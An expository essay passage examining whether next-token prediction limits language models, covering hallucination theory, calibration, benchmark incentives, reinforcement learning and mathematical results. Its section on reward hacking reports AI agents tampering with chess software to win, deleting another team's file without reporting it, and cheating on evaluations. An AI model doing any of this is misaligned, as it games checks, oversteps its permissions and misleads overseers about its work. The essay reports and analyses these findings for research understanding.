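Counting bytes is a crude way to compare a child's visual input with text. One moment of vision looks much like the next, so most of the child's bytes are predictable from earlier ones, while text is a summary of what somebody found worth recording. LeCun replies that this repetition is useful because it gives a learner regularities to discover. But people blind from birth also learn a great deal about the world, even about how things look, as Harnad agrees. Their case shows that the number of bytes arriving through the eyes is a poor measure of what a person can learn. It doesn't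 show that text is enough, because they still have touch, hearing and movement.

LeCun accepts that language models do well at code and mathematics, because reasoning in those fields consists largely of working with symbols. This exception narrows the claim to one about physical common sense. It gives no reason to expect a limit on knowledge that people hold mainly in words, such as most of law or history.

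LeCun's proposed remedy changes the objective as well as the data. A network can give a probability to each of 100,000 possible next tokens, but it can't list every possible next frame of a video. If it has to predict the pixels directly, it uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract representation instead, which can omit those details. One network represents the visible part of a scene, and another represents the hidden or future part. A third predicts the second representation from the first, and the loss measures the prediction error.

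The networks could minimize this loss by giving every scene the same representation. Their predictions would then be perfect but useless, so developers need extra measures to prevent this. The next-token loss doesn't have this problem, because its targets come from the text, which the network can't alter.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model that LeCun worked on, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could plan movements for arms in laboratories it had no data from, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generated detailed video of the possible outcomes. This supports LeCun's view that abstract prediction suits video. There is less evidence that text needs it, since training models to predict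 internal states, as described earlier, has brought only modest gains on ordinary language.

Defenders of the current approach reply that leading models no longer learn from text alone. This reply is stronger for models that also learn to act, because a model can receive images and still learn only to predict the text that goes with them. In a later summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and models from the company Physical Intelligence, which learn from images, language, and a robot's joint positions and movements. They think training preserves some internal states in these systems because those states help the robot change the world in a particular way.

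Such systems don't necessarily need a new kind of objective. Google's RT-2, from 2023, represented a robot's movements as tokens and learned to predict them much as a language model predicts words. It started from a model trained on text and images from the web. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur, although its robot training had not covered that instruction. What it had learned about the word "extinct" from the web was evidently connected to the world well enough to guide the robot's actions. V-JEPA 2's robots were not tested on this, because they received their goals as pictures.

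## Truth, plausibility and knowing what one does not know

A language model's statement can refer to real things and still be false. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think a model has no means of avoiding this, because it has "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". On their account, a model's output is right only when probable text happens to match the facts, or when something outside the model corrects it.

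This claim covers three abilities. A model can represent the truth, meaning its internal activity differs between true and false statements. It can also say what is true, and it can withhold an answer when it doesn't know. Pretraining rewards representing the truth if that helps predict later text. It rewards saying what is true only as often as the source texts do, and it rewards "I don't know" only where people would have written it.

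### Common and rare text

A model that learns from text frequencies should do better on common text than on rare text, even when the tasks are equally hard. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) Most of the tasks were puzzles that a simple procedure can solve.

One of them was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, a pattern that complexity can't explain. The three most common shifts on the web are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which online forums use to hide spoilers). GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with each of these shifts and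 less than 3% with any other.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Join the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit), or multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |

Sorting numbers was a useful check because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other.

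The content of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences when the answer was ordinary English, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. The cipher fully determines the answer, so a perfect decoder would ignore how common the answer is. An imperfect one has to weigh two things, as Bayes' rule describes:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

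If a model's unreliable decoding makes a word fit "emit" four times as well as "time", but "time" is 100 times as common, the model gives "time" 25 times the probability of "emit". People do much the same when they read bad handwriting. In one case, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The gap between common and rare shifts probably comes largely from the data, since a rare task supplies few examples under any objective. The bias toward ordinary sentences has more to do with the objective, which trains a model to use the frequency of text. But this bias causes errors only where the model can't decode reliably, and better decoding would also lower the loss. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that rare cases are harder for language models, not that models can't handle them.

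### Newer models on rare tasks

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, do much better on the rare versions. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1, which scored 99.9% on joining second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. Most of the gaps between common and rare tasks disappeared, though some came back on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". The answer's probability still affected o1's accuracy, which on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

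Better instructions also help with ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that writes task instructions automatically, and the method helped most with uncommon shifts. The instructions may have helped by explaining what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could already carry out much of the procedure but didn't apply it properly.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the same 80 programming problems in common and rare languages. GitHub has about 685,000 repositories labelled as Python, about 2,000 for Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than about 11%, even with the documentation in the prompt and several attempts.

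A few months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files and run their programs as often as they liked before submitting them. GPT-5.4, one of the five models in the earlier test, now solved 99.7% of the problems on average across four of the rare languages. It often did this by writing a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this, its score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

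So a strong model can get around its unfamiliarity with a language by using one it knows well, but the unfamiliarity remains. Weaker models benefited much less from the tools, and Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11%. Brainfuck is also hard by design, not just because it is rare. Whitespace is much rarer, with only 125 repositories, yet three of the six agents solved every problem in it.

Network size also matters. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers inserted an unusual task into the training text at controlled frequencies. Larger models learned the task at frequencies too low for smaller ones to learn it, although all the models had the same objective.

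### Telling true statements from false ones

Next-token prediction can reward a network for separating true statements from false ones, because true statements tend to appear together. At the rates in the earlier Canberra example, a text that gets one such fact right gets the next one right 79% of the time, compared with 49% for a text that gets the first one wrong. A model that registers whether the first statement was true can therefore predict the second better.

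In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer to study this effect. They trained it on text in which true statements occurred with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, it developed representations of true and false statements that a linear boundary could separate, and this lowered its loss. Experiments with pretrained language models supported the same explanation.

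This is direct evidence against the claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes truth from falsehood. But the objective here rewards recognising which statements tend to appear together. If careful writers all repeat the same mistake, learning to predict their text does not train a model to represent the mistake as false. A model can also represent a statement as false and still predict it. For example, recognising the errors in a forum post can make a model more likely to add another.

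### Why a good predictor invents birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't read. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 20% of further birthday statements will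 be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. For these people, the model can only spread its probability over the possible dates, nearly all of which are wrong.

The model may remember every birthday it has seen once. Their number matters because it indicates how many others are missing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced an earlier form of this argument. In the newer version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

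error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here w is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract only about one percentage point, so at a share of 20%, a calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 19%. With a million examples, they subtract more than 12 points, so the bound is much weaker.

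A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but that would raise its loss. Suppose that texts give a person's birthday 99% of the time and say it is unknown 1% of the time. A model that gave "unknown" a probability of 50% would have an average loss 0.64 nats higher than one that gave it 1%. The loss depends on how often writers say the birthday is unknown, not on whether the model knows it.

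The term δ makes this precise by comparing how often real text and the model's own text receive a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that δ is the size of the slope of the loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled together. If δ isn't zero, scaling them would lower the loss, so training should make δ small. A model that always says "I don't know" has a large δ.

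A second theorem relates how often a model writes false statements to how often it misjudges whether statements are true. The model is tested on a list in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors, and it counts as judging a statement valid if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate on this list. If it can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones at all, it misjudges about half the list and gets nearly every birthday wrong when it writes one.

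The errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text when data is missing. Predicting one token at a time is not the cause, because these results apply to any method that fits that distribution. If all the text were true, a model that matched the distribution perfectly would make no errors, but it would need far too much training data.

The original framework also does not define truth separately from the text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in that framework is just a statement the source can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

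Some confident errors are not caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 also said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found the one D. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a larger test, in which six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time with reasoning turned off and 99.3% with it set to high. The two Claude models among them made no mistakes in either setting.

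### Knowing how likely an answer is to be right

Calibration can also be useful. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The next-token loss favours calibrated probabilities for individual tokens, but people care about whole answers, which can be worded in many ways.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how confident models were in the meaning of their answers. They asked a model each question many times and used another language model to group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence,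 although nobody had trained them for this.

The explanation resembles Cao and Vempala's argument that if a model has a detectable flaw, its loss can be reduced. Suppose a model gives its top answers a probability of 70%, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should find such improvements when they are easy to learn.

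To make this correction, the network must estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely its answer is to mean Paris, though it doesn't need to estimate whether Paris is correct. This is a limited form of introspection, because it concerns the model's own future output. When a model reasons step by step, it often can't estimate this in advance, so the theory no longer predicts calibration. In the experiments, step-by-step reasoning did break calibration, even in base models.

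Post-training that included reinforcement learning also made calibration worse. OpenAI had already found something similar with GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. Models trained only to predict text gave better estimates of whether an answer was right, which is the opposite of what the critics' argument would suggest.

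However, a well-calibrated model can still answer badly. If it has no information about a subject, it can be perfectly calibrated by giving each answer a low probability. Its answers will then nearly always be wrong, and each may still sound certain. The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 suggest that its probability was spread over many dates, but none of its answers expressed doubt.

Becoming more certain during a calculation isn't always a good sign either. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues stopped models at several points in a written solution and sampled many ways of finishing it. They used these samples to estimate how uncertain the model was about its final answer and how much probability it gave to the right one. They then measured the correlation between gains in certainty and gains in that probability. A correlation of 1 means that the model always moved toward the right answer as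 it grew more certain, and a negative correlation means that it tended to move away.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K), base | School maths, instruction-tuned | Competition maths (MATH), base | Competition maths, instruction-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Instruction tuning made Llama's and Gemma's certainty a much better guide to whether their answers were correct. Training on worked solutions uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the improvement probably came from text in which the reasoning leads to correct answers. On school maths, certainty was already a good guide in the base version of Qwen2.5, which shows that a pretrained model can have this property.

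The signal doesn't always carry over to harder problems. For a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was 0.80 on school maths but −0.77 on competition maths. A monitor that relied on the model's growing certainty would work well on school maths but mislead its user on competition maths.

These results are compatible with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, who compared confidence with accuracy across many questions. A model can be too confident overall and still become more certain as it approaches the right answer.

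### Putting confidence into words

Most users see only the text of an answer, so a model's internal confidence helps them only if the model can express it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested a basic part of this skill by having models turn a probability into a phrase such as "unlikely" and then the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.4 nano and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters did worse than a program that ignores the original probability and always gives the same number. The full-size models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 came closer to the original probability than the small GPT-5.4 versions.

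Models can also fail to turn odds in a text into sensible predictions. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) gives the example of someone drawing a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o put 99.7% of its probability on "red". If the marbles in such texts followed the odds, the next-token loss would penalise this prediction heavily, at an average of 2.89 nats compared with 0.69 for an even split. GPT-4o had also been through post-training, so its answer doesn't show that pretraining produces this kind of overconfidence.

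### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training already reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and it can also teach a model to withhold an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinations entirely by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use for most purposes, but it shows that hallucinations are unavoidable only for models fitted to the distribution of text.

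Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% confident in its best answer. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing scores higher on average at any confidence above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure.

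A penalty of 1 point for wrong answers changes this. Guessing at 30% confidence now earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

points on average, and abstaining still earns 0. The model should then answer only if it is more than 50% confident. To set the threshold at some other confidence t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t), which is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main tests and stating the threshold in each question. They doubt that extra tests for hallucination would help much while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. They argue from incentives and do not report an experiment comparing models trained under different marking schemes. Their argument applies directly to training if developers use the same right-or-wrong marks as rewards in reinforcement learning.

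Both marking schemes produce a single number, but only one rewards guessing at 30% confidence. A model can follow the better scheme only if it can detect whether its confidence is above the threshold. Base models often have this information when they give short answers, but reinforcement learning can make it less reliable.

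## What reinforcement learning adds after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for answering correctly, whereas the next-token loss measures only how well the model predicts the source text, whether or not that text is correct. This stage is therefore the main test of the critics' first premise, that language models learn from one objective.

### From matching text to earning a reward

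The model writes several answers to a prompt x, and a program or another model gives each answer y a reward R(y). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the objective as the average reward of the model's own answers. To raise that average, training software uses the policy-gradient rule:

change in parameters ∝ average of (R(y) − b) × slope of log q(y | x)

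Here q(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to the answer it wrote, and b is the average reward for that prompt. The rule makes answers more likely if they scored above average and less likely if they scored below it. It works because the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the software can estimate the slope of the average reward by sampling answers. The reward itself doesn't need a slope, so a pass-or-fail test can train a network.

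Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each answer's reward gives a weight of 0.75 to every token in the right answers and −0.25 to every token in the wrong ones. These weights multiply the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities. Pretraining uses the same kind of gradient, but its text comes from the training data and every token has a weight of 1.

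The weight applies to the whole response, including any bad step that didn't make the final answer wrong. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure that the written reasoning affects that answer, or that a reader could work out the answer from it.

The two objectives also have different optimal solutions. After "The capital of Australia is" in a forum post, the next-token loss was lowest when the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 45% and "Sydney" 55%. If the reward is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", the average reward equals the probability of "Canberra", so it is highest at 100%. Always giving the likelier answer also maximizes reward when nobody is sure which answer is right. If one answer is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, always giving the first yields an average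 reward of 0.60, while giving each as often as it is right yields 0.52. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning makes models less well calibrated.

*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) illustrates the difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning with two chess programs. One learns from a database of grandmasters' games and predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other is an idealised engine that has explored every possible game and chooses the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but nobody would call the second a predictor. A language model after reinforcement learning is between the two, because it first learned to predict human text, as the first program learned to predict human moves, and then explored only the answers it wrote during training.

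Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as more of the same kind of training, and they are right that it updates the model with nearly the same calculation as pretraining. But the number used in training now measures something other than how well the model matches text, and it can measure correctness when answers are checked automatically. The first premise is therefore true if it means only that the software follows one number at each step, since not everything a finished model learned came from matching text.

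### Several criteria in one reward

Rewards often combine several criteria. The usual way to turn people's preferences into a number is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the backbone of reward modelling. It assumes that

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

When a reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. When A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Developers train the reward model so that these probabilities fit the choices people made. The score has to cover honesty, tone, length and much else, and Lambert notes that it is also affected by the raters' culture and the layout of the page on which they chose.

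The penalty for drifting from the earlier model enters by subtraction:

total reward = score − β × (log q(y | x) − log q₀(y | x))

Here q₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the best possible model under this formula, the probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. With scores of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney" and a β of 0.5, the forum-post probability of "Canberra" rises from 45% to 86% instead of 100%. So the frequencies learned in pretraining still influence the result, and an answer that had zero probability in the old model would stay at zero.

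Written criteria like DeepSeek's and automatic checks can add further terms to the reward, such as a small bonus for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. An automatic check can also produce preference data. In Lambert's example, the software prompts a model twice for a description of the ocean, once with an instruction to write only in lower case and once without it. It then marks the lower-case version as preferred, so no person has to judge the pair.

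A developer who uses a ready-made reward model may not know which qualities it rewards. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method for identifying them. It starts from copies of a model saved at intervals during training. A language model compares the copies' answers to the same prompts and proposes descriptions of what changed, such as "increase response length". Other language models score the answers on each description. Obj-Disco keeps the description that best explains the reward, then repeatedly looks for another that explains what is left over. The result is a short list of objectives with weights.

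To test such a list, the researchers trained a new model on it and scored that model with the original reward. The new model consistently reached more than 90% of the score of a model trained on the original reward. This shows that the list is a good substitute, though a different list might do equally well. People also found the objectives hard to recognise from examples. Given four descriptions, they picked the right one 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

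In one case, the researchers examined a public reward model meant to measure helpfulness. Obj-Disco assigned a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to longer answers, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. It found an unwanted objective in 59% of 34 trials, while asking a language model to look at a sample of answers found none. So a single reward can contain several objectives, including some that the developer didn't choose.

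### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. If a model finds the right answer with probability p on each try, it finds it at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 8 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 7.7% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.1% |

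If a model has a 1% chance of answering a problem correctly, training with eight tries per problem will produce a right answer fairly soon, and each success makes the next more likely. If the chance is 0.001%, training may never produce one. When all eight answers are wrong, they all earn the average reward, so the policy-gradient rule gives each answer a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

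Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. They gave mathematics, programming and visual problems to models before and after this training, and counted a problem as solved if any of k tries succeeded, a measure called pass@k. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

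For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success on a single try rises from 10% to 45%, but with 100 tries the base model would almost certainly solve both problems and the trained model only one. In one of the group's training runs, success on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

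Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning was already available in their base models. Part of their evidence is thin, because they checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model on only two problems. Their comparison of which problems each model solved is stronger, because on a hard competition test the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't.

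One objection is that many tries also give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. But Yue and colleagues checked some of the rare successes by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the problems, and guessing can't explain programs that pass a full set of tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that the measure ignores reliability, and proposes also counting how many problems a model solves in at least a given share of its tries. By that standard, a model that goes from solving problems in 1% of its tries to solving them in 90% has improved a good deal, even if we don't call that a new ability.

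A model trained to imitate worked solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model however many tries each was given. Such imitation uses the next-token loss, the objective that critics regard as limiting. In this comparison, it extended what the model could do, while reinforcement learning didn't, apparently because the imitated solutions contained methods that the model had not found by itself.

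### Longer training and combined skills

The best-known reply to Yue's group came from ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Yue's group saw training as only reweighting answers the model could already produce, while the ProRL group argued that long training lets a model solve a wider range of problems and keeps it ahead of the original model. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile these views by describing two stages of training. Training first concentrates probability on answers that already work, which can narrow the range of problems the model solves. If training continues, it can begin to favour answers that were rare at the start.

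*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. A fair number of problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, but as training went on, a growing number of others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new ones. Training on the problems that the model solved most rarely raised the total above the base model's, while training on problems that it already solved often could lower it. On this evidence, the narrowing comes partly from which problems developers keep training on.

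*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model could learn to solve a problem it practically never solved before. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the model gets each right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the problem once in 100,000 tries, too rarely to learn from. But it does earn rewards on easier problems that need only one of these steps. If training on them raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the five-step problem 59% of the time. Whether training "created" or "elicited" this ability depends partly on whether one is describing the steps, which the model could already sometimes do, or the whole solution, which it practically never reached.

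Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where in an answer reinforcement learning makes a difference. They used a model with 4 billion parameters that solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems per try before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after it. They then had the base model write the answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This mixture solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering nine-tenths of the gain.

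Surprisingly, some of the gain came from the first word alone. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. The later replacements mattered more. Confidence alone doesn't explain their effect, since using the base model's own first choice at the same positions gave only 14.7%. Another method, which favours whole answers that are already probable under the base model, brought no consistent gain on these problems.

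The training changed more than the 4% suggests, because each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The mixture's answers were also nearly twice as long as the base model's. Still, the base model wrote the other 96%, so it could evidently carry out most of the steps once the borrowed tokens had set the direction. With 256 tries per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, which suggests that the training had removed some useful variety.

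For small models and moderate amounts of training, most of the measured gain from reinforcement learning is in reliability. The 2026 studies are evidence against treating the base model's range as a fixed limit, but none of them shows how far beyond it much larger models can get.

### Open problems in mathematics

Some of the strongest evidence of what the full sequence of training can achieve comes from mathematics, where proofs can be checked step by step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof, but four days after the release nobody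 had confirmed that the statements the computer checked matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder also says that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that this has no precedent in the history of science.

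Most of OpenAI's results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples. This doesn't support the idea that models are mainly good at trying many cases until one refutes a conjecture.

These proofs were not in the training text, so learning from human writing does not limit a model to what people have already worked out. The proofs do use what people have written. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended the work. OpenAI's model found new uses for the trick, which turned up with both papers in its solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart".

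The results can't show what pretraining would have achieved alone, because the systems behind them also used later training, long computation and many attempts. Alpöge also worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its proofs, so outsiders can't tell how often a base model would have found the others. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a proof checker can identify a correct proof among many failed attempts, and no similar check exists for most questions of policy or taste.

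Even so, either side of the dispute about new abilities, if right, weakens the critics' argument. If reinforcement learning created the ability to prove these theorems, then a model can acquire through a second objective what it could not get from the first. If reinforcement learning only made an existing ability reliable, then a model trained to predict text could already, even if rarely, find proofs that no mathematician had found.

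### Satisfying the reward instead of its purpose

A model that learns to get high scores may get them in ways the developer didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. McGoldrick's ideal engine chooses whatever move is most likely to win, and in an experiment by Palisade Research, models tried to win by going outside the rules of chess. The researchers told OpenAI's o3 to win against Stockfish, a chess program it could not beat. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 never won a normal game, but it tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of runs.

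In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The models worked as agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and each rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

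| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating without giving up reinforcement learning. However, the tracker tests finished models, so it can't show which part of their training made the difference.

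The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in every one of its capability tests, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks per model, the rates included 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. More capable models didn't cheat more, and CyberScoop reports that the researchers suspect that training methods are responsible. A study Anthropic published in August 2026 gives more direct evidence. According to Faisal, models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other situations.

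## What a single number can and cannot express

The critics' fourth premise was that human judgement needs several motives, and that one number cannot represent them. The second claim is mathematical, and decision theorists worked out in the 1940s which preferences a single number can represent. It can combine however many motives a person has, but it can't reproduce every way people weigh them against one another.

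### Two claims about reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that anything people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the learner receives over time.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim, although Sutton is a co-author. It proposes that intelligence and its abilities arise from maximising reward, and that almost any reward can produce them if the environment is rich enough. Suppose a machine gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. The evidence from real systems comes mostly from games. AlphaZero received 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of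 the game. In Go it learned new openings and how to balance influence against territory, and in chess it learned to keep its king safe.

The reward hypothesis is about which goals a number can express, while "Reward is enough" is about which abilities a learner gains by pursuing such a goal. Either could be true without the other. A learner rewarded for collecting pebbles might become very intelligent even if no number could express what people mean by justice, and a number might express justice perfectly even if no learner could maximise it.

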